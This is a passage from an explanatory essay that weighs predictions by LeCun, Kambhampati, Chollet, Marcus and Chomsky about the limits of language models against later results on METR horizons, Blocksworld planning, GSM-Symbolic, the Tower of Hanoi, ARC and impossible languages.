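In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton allowed the rate to change during a task, which amounts to a success rate of

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the success rates these values imply for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

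| Length of task | Constant failure rate | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do much better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, though still not as well as people with the same horizon. On short tasks, they do worse than a constant rate would predict. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 99% of tasks lasting 23 minutes. With *k* at 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks lasting less than a minute and a half. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a figure 20 times longer than Hamilton's, so the length of task that models can complete with 99% reliability remains uncertain.

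One of METR's own figures suggests that random slips are not the main cause of failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were like a coin toss, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about one task in 32. GPT-5 evidently could do some of these tasks but not others, and task length explained only a limited part of the difference.

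ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they come with full instructions and a program can score the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These gaps are a good reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of an employee's work. They don't support the argument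 from compounding errors, though, because messy instructions and missing context would hinder a model however it produced its text.

### An object on a table

LeCun's most famous example concerns what text can teach. In the 2022 interview, he said anyone can see that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He concluded that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this".

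In the essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) lists this among sceptics' failed predictions and says that GPT-4 handled such questions with ease a year later. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned the answer from the interview itself, since nearly all of its pre-training text dates from before the interview. But GPT-4 could also take in images, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it learned from them, so the model isn't an ideal test of a claim about text.

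Microsoft researchers had earlier asked a text-only version of GPT-4 how to make a stable stack of a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested putting the book at the bottom, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, and laying the laptop on the eggs, with the bottle and the nail on top. This is a single example that the researchers chose to publish, but it takes the same kind of knowledge as LeCun's table example, and more of it.

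Relevant evidence predated the interview. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the test-taker picks which of two ways of doing something would work, such as using an empty water bottle to suck up an egg yolk. In 2020 GPT-3, which learned only from text, scored 82.8%, compared with about 95% for people and 50% for guessing. OpenAI found possible overlap with the training data for 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored about three points lower without them.

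The prediction failed, at least for questions asked and answered in words. LeCun was probably right that hardly anyone writes down that objects move with the table they are on. But people write a great deal that depends on this fact, such as stories in which someone bumps a table and spills the coffee. A model that has learned it will predict those stories better. LeCun's argument holds only if a model can learn nothing beyond what a text states outright.

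### Writing without a plan

Newman made the most careful version of the argument about planning. Language models are trained on finished books, but not on the outlines, false starts and revisions that produced them. Someone writing a textbook may realise mid-chapter that an idea needs to come earlier and go back to change the outline, so the next step in writing is often not the next word. Newman compared this to long multiplication, which schools teach as a procedure because children couldn't work it out from a list of answers. In ten attempts, GPT-4 never correctly multiplied 3,523 by 5,573.

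One claim is that a model producing a single token at a time can't plan ahead. Anthropic tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, by examining Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

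They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green" but didn't rhyme. The same changes had little effect elsewhere in the text. The intended ending also influenced the words leading up to it, including "like" in the original line.

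The experiment shows that a model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Training can produce this kind of planning because the network uses what it computed at earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. If choosing a rhyme early makes the end of the line easier to predict, training will favour choosing it early. However, the plan covered only one line, and Anthropic cautions that its methods gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Planning a rhyme also does not mean that a model can solve formal planning problems, which models of the same period often failed to solve.

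Newman also claimed that models can't learn a long process from its finished products, and he was partly right. He thought developers would have to train models on the process itself, either by recording people at work or through trial and error. He pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which first learned to predict 57% of expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by trial and error, rewarding correct answers the way AlphaGo was rewarded for winning games. Models also got better at multiplication. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng found that o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four.

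Newman overestimated how hard this would be. He thought each important skill might need its own training methods, and he called language models a side track on the way to human-level intelligence. He was "fairly skeptical" that they would learn to talk themselves through a complex task step by step, perhaps with suitable examples added to their training, but something close to that happened. Ordinary text also contained at least a little of this process, since researchers found that the base model behind R1-Zero sometimes rechecked its own work before any of this training.

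His doubts about tasks that nobody can score automatically have held up better. He asked how anyone would grade a million machine-written novels. METR's November 2026 tests included open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

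### Learning from the physical world

LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes him repeating the compounding argument and recommending his own design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. To act, a system built on it would predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best. LeCun accepts that reasoning models search for answers too, but thinks searching by writing out words is inefficient and won't work for most of what people and animals do. After leaving Meta, he founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build models of the physical world.

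Yann LeCun's best argument is about how much a child learns, and how quickly. In a second interview, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he said that language models can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can, or clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. He often adds an estimate of the data a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 20 megabytes a second the optic nerves would have carried roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model in 2024.

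The number of bytes is a weak measure, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without sight. The point about learning speed is stronger. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed far more than 20 hours of driving to train them.

Robots have made some progress on household chores. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. Its model, π0.5, started from a network trained on images and text and was then trained on recordings of robots at work. So LeCun's claim about chores may be failing, but only for a different kind of system from the one he named. His own approach has also produced results in V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. That model was trained on more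 than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun also predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use the current kind of language model, at least as the central component of an AI system. In December 2026 the leading AI products were still built around such models, though the five-year period does not end until January 2030.

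## Approximate retrieval: planning problems, puzzles and ARC

LeCun expected long answers to go wrong regardless of topic. Other critics thought success depended largely on whether the problem was familiar. In their view, a language model stores text and methods from its training data, finds the closest match to the question, and adapts it. It should therefore do well on familiar problems but fail on disguised or much larger versions of them, and on new problems that match nothing it has stored. Researchers can create such problems deliberately, so this claim is easier to test than a claim about meaning.

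### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, works on automated planning, in which a program looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. His group tested GPT-3 on planning problems in 2022, and it did poorly. He gave his explanation in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). A database returns the exact record it stored, but a language model rebuilds an answer word by word from patterns in its training text, a process Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". He thinks this accounts for both the models' creativity and their hallucinations, because they mix stored material whether or not the result is true.

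A correct answer is weak evidence against this view, because a language model has been trained on nearly every published question. Kambhampati gives the example of job interviewers who ask why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning at first, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has prepared.

He discounts several other kinds of evidence too. If a person who knows the answer keeps prompting the model until it gets there, the answer may be coming from the person, as with Clever Hans. A plan for a wedding can look fine because nobody tries to execute it exactly as written. When his group asked models to check their own plans, the results got worse, because the models rejected good plans and accepted bad ones. He also says that training a model on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval. This last point is the weakest. Every ability a model has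 comes from training, so a critic who counts all trained ability as retrieval has made the claim untestable.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in *Position* (2024) that autoregressive language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They recommended having a model suggest plans and a separate program check them.

### Blocksworld and its disguise

The group's main test is *PlanBench* (2022), and its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks between stacks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A solver who tries to get A onto B first takes C off A, stacks A on B, and then has to take A off again to put B on C. The shortest plan takes six steps and puts B on C before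 putting A on B.

Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules and changes the words. A block that sits on another "craves" it, for instance, and an empty hand is "harmony". Here is the same plan in both versions:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
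| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The prompt lists what each odd action requires and what it changes, so a solver doesn't need to know that the problem is about blocks. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, while a system that looks for similar text should do much worse on the second.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems in each version, with three to five blocks per problem. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt. Fast Downward is a conventional planner.

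| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and one of the disguised ones. When the researchers gave it a key to the disguised terms, such as "attack" for picking up a block, it still solved only 10%. People would probably find "feast object b from object c" confusing too, but someone with the key could translate the problem back into blocks and solve it. This is good evidence that models of that generation depended heavily on familiar wording.

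Within a week of its release, o1-preview, an early version of o1, had outperformed earlier models on these problems. The group replaced the names with random strings of letters and digits, in case the Mystery wording had entered its training data since 2022. It still solved 37% of the problems, while earlier models had solved none. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found much the same in Logistics, a set of delivery problems, where o1-preview solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random ones. The group, which had called earlier models approximate retrievers, described o1 as an "approximate reasoner".

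They also tested o1-preview on 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks, and it solved only 24%. They altered another 100 problems to make them impossible, and it recognised 27 of these but gave a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and it took about 40 seconds on an ordinary problem. The planner Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer, and its answers are guaranteed to be correct.

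### Planning in 2025 and 2026

For a while, the results still fit the retrieval theory fairly well. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) found that models did well at stacking blocks and operating lifts, tasks that were probably in their training data, but struggled in two domains where the actions depend on one another in more complicated ways. Those domains may just have been harder, though. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, did very well on both ordinary and disguised Blocksworld. It typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 reasoning tokens to solve a disguised problem, far more than for an ordinary one.

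Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) and extended it to newer models in 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard problems. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three conventional planners they tested, had won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

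| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners on the ordinary versions and came within three problems of the best one on the disguised versions. The comparison didn't account for efficiency, and the planners were far more efficient. They had a single processor core and 30 minutes per problem, while the models ran on large clusters of chips. The planners are also clearly better at finding the shortest plan, as opposed to any plan that works.

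Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, so it might have drawn on similar problems from its training data. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in the four domains it recognised and by the same number in the other four, so recognition can't explain much of its success.

The 2024 claim by Kambhampati and colleagues was about autoregressive language models working by themselves. DeepSeek-R1 is such a model, with no planner or search program attached, and it solved 93 new problems disguised with random strings for names. The prediction therefore failed for the kind of system they named. A narrower claim, limited to models without reasoning training, has held up much better. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, solved none of the disguised problems.

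### Oliver's kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for the same weakness in school mathematics. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates with changeable names and numbers, then gave 25 models 50 versions of each problem. A model should do equally well on every version if it had learned the method, but better on the originals if it had memorised the published questions.

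They also made harder versions with two extra clauses, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A small Llama model and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models.

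| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 74 | 75 | 28 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models cannot reason logically and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers give little support to this claim. GPT-4o was unaffected, and the drops for most other models were small. In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops would not be significant under a different statistical test, which other researchers had argued was more suitable. The extra clauses hurt small models badly but made almost no difference to o1-preview.

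The irrelevant remark hurt every model's performance, which is the paper's strongest result. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the remark mostly didn't help. School problems rarely include information that the pupil should ignore, so a model may have learned from its training data to use every number in a problem, much as the retrieval theory would predict. Children may well have the same bad habit. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect a schoolchild with a real grasp of mathematics to be confused by a change of names, but they didn't test any children.

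The paper also suggested that more training data would not improve the models' reasoning. Part of the evidence was an experiment in which extra training on questions with one added clause didn't help a small model with questions that had two. But in the same paper's results, o1-preview handled questions with two added clauses about as well as questions with none.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next paper made problems larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to shift the whole stack to another peg. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

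*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives *T*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves with eight discs and 1,023 with ten. The method is the same at every size, so a solver who understands it should only become slower and more error-prone as discs are added.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The fourth puzzle was a form of Blocksworld. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

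Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight discs. R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts at eight discs and almost none at nine. On the other puzzles, accuracy collapsed at sizes that take far fewer moves to solve, such as four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and three pairs in the river crossing (11 moves). As the puzzles approached the size where a model failed, the model also started to write less working, although it had plenty of its 64,000 tokens left.

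Two findings bear directly on retrieval. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, but went wrong by about the fourth move of the river crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. The models also did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the algorithm and they only had to follow it.

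### A "knockout blow" and the replies

Gary Marcus discussed the paper that month in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, where he called it "pretty devastating". He thought it confirmed an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but break down outside it. He wrote that if models couldn't solve a puzzle that first-year students program a computer to solve, the chances that models like Claude or o3 would reach general intelligence were "truly remote".

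He also admitted that the argument is weakened by the fact that many people fail at eight discs too. He answered that nobody should want an artificial general intelligence with human lapses, since computers exist to do long, tedious work reliably. It is fair to want reliability from a machine, but unreliability doesn't show that a system is only retrieving, and nobody draws that conclusion about a person who loses track at move 90.

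Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and later said the comment had begun as a joke, but it made two serious objections. The first was about length. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so the full answer soon outgrows the limit of 64,000:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
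|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

This makes the results for 13 or more discs meaningless, but it can't explain a collapse at eight or nine. Lawsen's comment acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some answers, but not those where the model made an illegal move. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50.

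The second objection was that the river crossings with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people. Apple's researchers had mistakenly marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles, and the revised paper drops them, along with the towers of more than 12 discs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the collapse came earlier, at three pairs, where a solution exists. They also ran R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, to check whether unlucky choices were the cause, and it failed at similar or smaller sizes.

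Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the tower with 15 discs, and in a small number of trials they nearly always got it right. This shows that they could produce the method, but it isn't evidence against retrieval, since the program is in many textbooks and a retriever would find it easily. By the same reasoning, mistakes in a list of 255 moves are only weak evidence for retrieval, because they show that the models carried out a known method badly.

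Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead researchers, told Marcus that he considered the models' process not logical because they failed to solve the puzzle even when given the algorithm. To meet the objection that models had already learned the Hanoi algorithm, the team repeated the experiment with checker jumping, and supplying the algorithm again didn't help. But the checker-jumping algorithm tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it would have to carry out a search, which is much more work than following a list of steps.

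Later experiments suggest that much depends on the setup. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they solved it in stages. The same models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the puzzles had solutions. These crossings are fairly easy despite their size, because a boat for four allows a simple repeating method in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the tower with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system prompted a small OpenAI model for one move at a time, reminded it of the method and took votes among its answers. Because the surrounding program did a lot of the work, this is evidence about a different kind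 of system, but it does show that the model could do the individual steps.

Apple's results were sound for the mid-sized puzzles and the models of early 2025. Later results count against the paper's further suggestion that current approaches may be reaching "fundamental barriers" to reasoning that generalises. The models it tested failed at Blocksworld with about 30 blocks, but within a year Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems that Corrêa and colleagues set, without tools. Marcus's more modest conclusion, that language models are no substitute for a good conventional algorithm where one exists, is still good advice for anyone paying for the computing.

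### Chollet's templates and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had a more general version of the retrieval theory. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill from intelligence. A programmer can give a machine almost any amount of skill at chess by writing in enough rules or supplying enough games, but that skill is little evidence of how well the machine would play a different game. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and the amount of practice it had.

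He later described a language model as a store of small programs, or templates, learned from text. The prompt selects one, and the model runs it on whatever the prompt contains. The model can do much more than copy, since a template for summing two numbers works on numbers it has never seen. But if no stored template fits, the model can't put together a new one on the spot. In June 2024 he said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that enlarging the store would raise a model's scores without making the model more intelligent.

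Chollet designed a test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the grids show green outlines on a black background, and the rule is to turn black squares yellow if green completely encloses them. Squares inside an outline with a gap stay black. A person can see the rule in a few seconds. Every task has its own rule, and ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, keeps some tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

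For five years the results seemed to support Chollet strongly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, although the models had improved enormously at almost everything else. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ARC tasks, but the test used private ones.

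### Is a reasoning model a different kind of system?

Chollet immediately accepted the result, calling it a surprising and important advance. He wrote that o3 had overcome the basic limitation of language models, their inability to recombine learned knowledge for new tasks. He guessed that it did this by using a language model to guide a search through many possible chains of reasoning. On this account, his claim about language models was still correct because o3 was a different kind of system.

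This reply is more credible from Chollet than it would be from most critics, because he had said in advance what kind of system might succeed. He had long recommended combining neural networks with a search for programs. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt did roughly this when he had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each task and kept those that fitted the examples. The method scored about 50% on public ARC tasks. Kambhampati's distinction between retrievers and reasoners, by contrast, came after o1's results.

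Some theory also supports the distinction. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* cites a mathematical result that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 also fit the distinction. DeepSeek's V3 scored about 7%, and R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model to reason at length, scored about 16%.

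But the same comparison makes it harder to argue that R1 is no longer a language model. R1 has the same architecture as V3, produces text in the same way, and differs only in its training. Researchers at OpenAI likewise described o3 as a language model trained further with reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. Chollet's guess about a built-in search may have been wrong. If so, the kind of network he described as a store of templates learned to combine those templates by writing out its attempts and checking them.

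The prediction therefore held for models that answer straight away and failed for reasoning models. Whether reasoning models count as a different kind of system is partly a matter of definition, but someone who read Chollet in mid-2024 and concluded that the industry's main line of research couldn't produce a good score on ARC would have been wrong within six months.

### Three versions of ARC

ARC Prize has since replaced the test twice. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but uses rules that interact or depend on context. For each task, at least two people found the solution within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people.

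| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o, about 5% (2024) | o3 preview, 75.7% to 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3, 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Leading models, under 1% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% (November 2026) |

The 3% comes from *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues (2025), and the result of under 1% from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The newest scores appear in two articles by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table are for the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, the first perfect score by any model. That is nearly 30 points above its standard score, which shows how much the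 software around a model can affect its score.

Chollet has set harder tests as models passed his earlier ones, which can look like moving the goalposts, and the record on this is mixed. When o3 did well in December 2024, he said that it was not yet a general intelligence and predicted that it would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a test he had been working on since 2022. The released version of o3 scored 3%. He also gave a criterion for when general intelligence will have arrived, which is when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The later tests apply that criterion, so he didn't invent them as excuses after a failure.

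In 2024 a low score on ARC was supposed to reveal a limit of language models that larger models wouldn't overcome. Later low scores, such as 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, reflected only the abilities of the models of the day and were a poor guide to the next ones. Models took five years to do well on the first test and less than two on the second. On the third, they went from almost nothing to more than 70% in eight months. In the same interview in June 2024, the host asked Chollet whether a model that scored 80% within a year would be a general intelligence. He said it quite possibly would, but he would rather see that score from a model trained only on basic knowledge of things like objects and counting. No leading developer has tried this.

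That condition matters because a high score doesn't measure efficiency. Private tasks stop a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on huge numbers of similar puzzles, in which case the score again reflects skill gained through practice. Chollet warned about this in 2019. But the theory's defenders could also use his warning to explain away any success, by attributing it to practice that nobody has measured. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses the measurement problem by counting the player's actions in the game, but it doesn't count what the model practised beforehand.

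## Plagiarism and remixing: whether anything new could come out

Kambhampati and Chollet expected models to fail on unfamiliar problems. People who call language models plagiarists also see a limit, but they say that anything good in the output came from someone else. They think a system built from existing text can rearrange it but will never produce a new idea.

Noam Chomsky gave the analogy its best-known wording in early 2023, in an interview about student essays. Open Culture's *Noam Chomsky on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he called ChatGPT "basically high-tech plagiarism" and a way of avoiding learning. Part of his complaint was about students handing in text they didn't write, which is cheating whatever the model can do. But he also described the model itself, saying that it finds regularities in an "astronomical amount" of data and strings them together, according to The Decoder's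 *ChatGPT is "high-tech plagiarism" for lazy learners, says Noam Chomsky*.

That March, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) made a broader argument in a *New York Times* op-ed, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They conceded that such programs could help with computer programming or suggest rhymes for light verse, but called their defects "ineradicable". They argued that human minds look for explanations, while machine learning only describes and predicts. Watumull had asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. It summarised the usual arguments and declined to take a side, which they called "plagiarism and apathy and obviation". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that OpenAI had chosen to train ChatGPT not to take sides. Aaronson was working for OpenAI at the time, but his point is a good one, because post-training could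 have produced a more opinionated chatbot from the same base model.

Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column written after the 2024 Nobel Prizes, argues that text generators build their output one word at a time, and that this works against their producing "new ideas and insights". The columnist changed a word or two in the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. Switching didn't help in any of the six variants, but ChatGPT recommended it every time, even when the host had opened a door and revealed the car. This is good evidence that the ChatGPT of the time relied on a familiar answer, but results from one puzzle are weak evidence about whether a model could ever have a new idea.

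Every English sentence rearranges existing words, so being made from old material can't by itself rule out novelty. The op-ed supplies the missing premise that real creativity needs constraints. It argues that people can explain things because their minds limit what they can learn and conjecture, and that models have no such limits. Its main evidence that models lack them is a claim about languages.

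### Languages no child could learn

Chomsky thinks children are born with a universal grammar, a set of built-in limits on what a human language can be, which lets them learn quickly from little data. One proposed limit is that grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases, not on counting words. To form the question "Is the man who is tall happy?", an English speaker moves the main verb, however many words come before it. A language that made a sentence negative by always adding "not" after the third word would be impossible under this limit.

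The op-ed claims that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". In an email that Marcus quotes in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Chomsky called this flaw "irremediable". He wrote that improving a model's performance on real languages would only make the flaw clearer, because the model would get better at impossible languages too.

The op-ed linked to one experiment, which used an older kind of network. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a much larger test on GPT-2. They rewrote a collection of English text according to various unnatural rules and trained five models from scratch on each version. The table applies some of their rules to one sentence, treating each word as a token.

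| Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | very bookshelf He his messy cleans |
| Fixed shuffle, the same for all sentences of equal length | messy He bookshelf cleans his very |
| Local shuffle within each group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Even positions first, then odd | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
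| Reversal after a marker, R, at a random point | He cleans R bookshelf messy very his |
| Singular marker, S, four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

They used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted new text in its own language. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average training penalty. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

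Ordinary English had lower perplexity than any of the shuffled languages throughout training. The random shuffle was the hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. Perplexity on reversed text was much closer to normal, and moving the verb marker made very little difference to overall perplexity. Kallini and colleagues therefore tested the marker itself, and found that the models predicted it best when it came directly after the verb. The models also learned to count four words ahead, but not as well. Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

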